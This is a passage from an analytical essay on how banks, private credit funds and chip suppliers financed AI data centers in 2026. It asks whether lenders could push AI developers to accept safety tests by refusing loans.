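SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, still drew $73 billion of orders for a $25 billion sale, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The Amazon figures come from Fortune (2026). CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner, is building a data center for Meta. 董 reports that CleanSpark's investors wanted compensation for construction risk even though Meta will be the tenant.

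By October, Société Générale, SMBC and MUFG had become more selective about data center loans, according to 董. These banks had helped lead some of the largest deals, including an $18 billion loan for an Oracle project in New Mexico. Oracle then told the project's developer that power delays might excuse it from some obligations, which made lenders study their contracts more closely. But nobody had withdrawn a major deal.

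The pullback deepened after 5 November, when Nasdaq 100 companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in a day. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some banks were reluctant to finance new deals even with guarantees from Anthropic or Google. The people interviewed cited the market fall, loan books already full of AI debt, and the possibility that the new Congress would restrict data centers. Nobody in the report mentioned the safety of AI models. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) had described similar financial doubts in October.

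By one estimate, global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI*). But June was unusual because Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds, which together could account for more than half of the drop.

A lender worried about losses may agree to finance a data center if the company offers 9 percent interest instead of 7 and finds a stronger guarantor, but a lender with a safety rule would still refuse until the AI developer accepted the safety tests. Lenders worried about losses also prefer the richest borrowers, so a credit squeeze could shift construction towards Alphabet and Meta without making anyone more careful.

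Lenders' fear of losses can still help campaigners indirectly. American communities had adopted more than 500 local bans on data centers by the end of July, according to *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026). Each ban raises the risk of delay, which lenders have to consider even if they don't share the residents' concerns. But the bans mostly affect where companies build, and a company can look for another site.

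### Who else would lend

If banks adopted a safety rule, borrowers would look for money elsewhere. Private credit funds are the most obvious substitute, and chip suppliers are increasingly helping them. In 2026 Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion to buy chips for Anthropic through a leasing company. The Next Web (2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, agreed to cover losses on roughly $31 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying and the used chips sell for too little to cover the debt.

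Broadcom's support made most of the loan much cheaper. Investors received 5.75 percent on $24 billion of protected debt, but 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion without protection, according to The Paypers. Part of the gap exists because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. They have the strongest financial reason to ask about AI safety, since a serious accident could leave Anthropic unable to pay. Broadcom has a similar reason, but it also earns money when Anthropic buys more chips.

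The three firms plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Quartz. Stan reports that Nvidia has also recruited Apollo, BlackRock and KKR for a $500 billion financing effort. Gulf funding is limited, since Saudi banks cannot fund all the projects planned in their own country. A government that wanted data centers for economic or military reasons could lend the money itself or guarantee other lenders' loans.

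Still, a joint rule by the largest banks could make a difference. The same few banks recur in the biggest construction loans, and private funds may not be able to replace all of them quickly. The rule would most affect neoclouds and the developers that depend on them, such as OpenAI. American banks might face legal trouble over it, because fair-access laws in states such as Florida limit when banks can refuse customers because of their industry.

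The richest developers could often do without these lenders. Meta made a profit of $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost enough to pay for the Hyperion campus. It could not finance everything from profits, because it had also committed to $183 billion of leases that had not yet started and $238 billion of other contracts. If lenders refused, Meta would have to choose which projects to keep, but it could still build its most important data centers with its own money.
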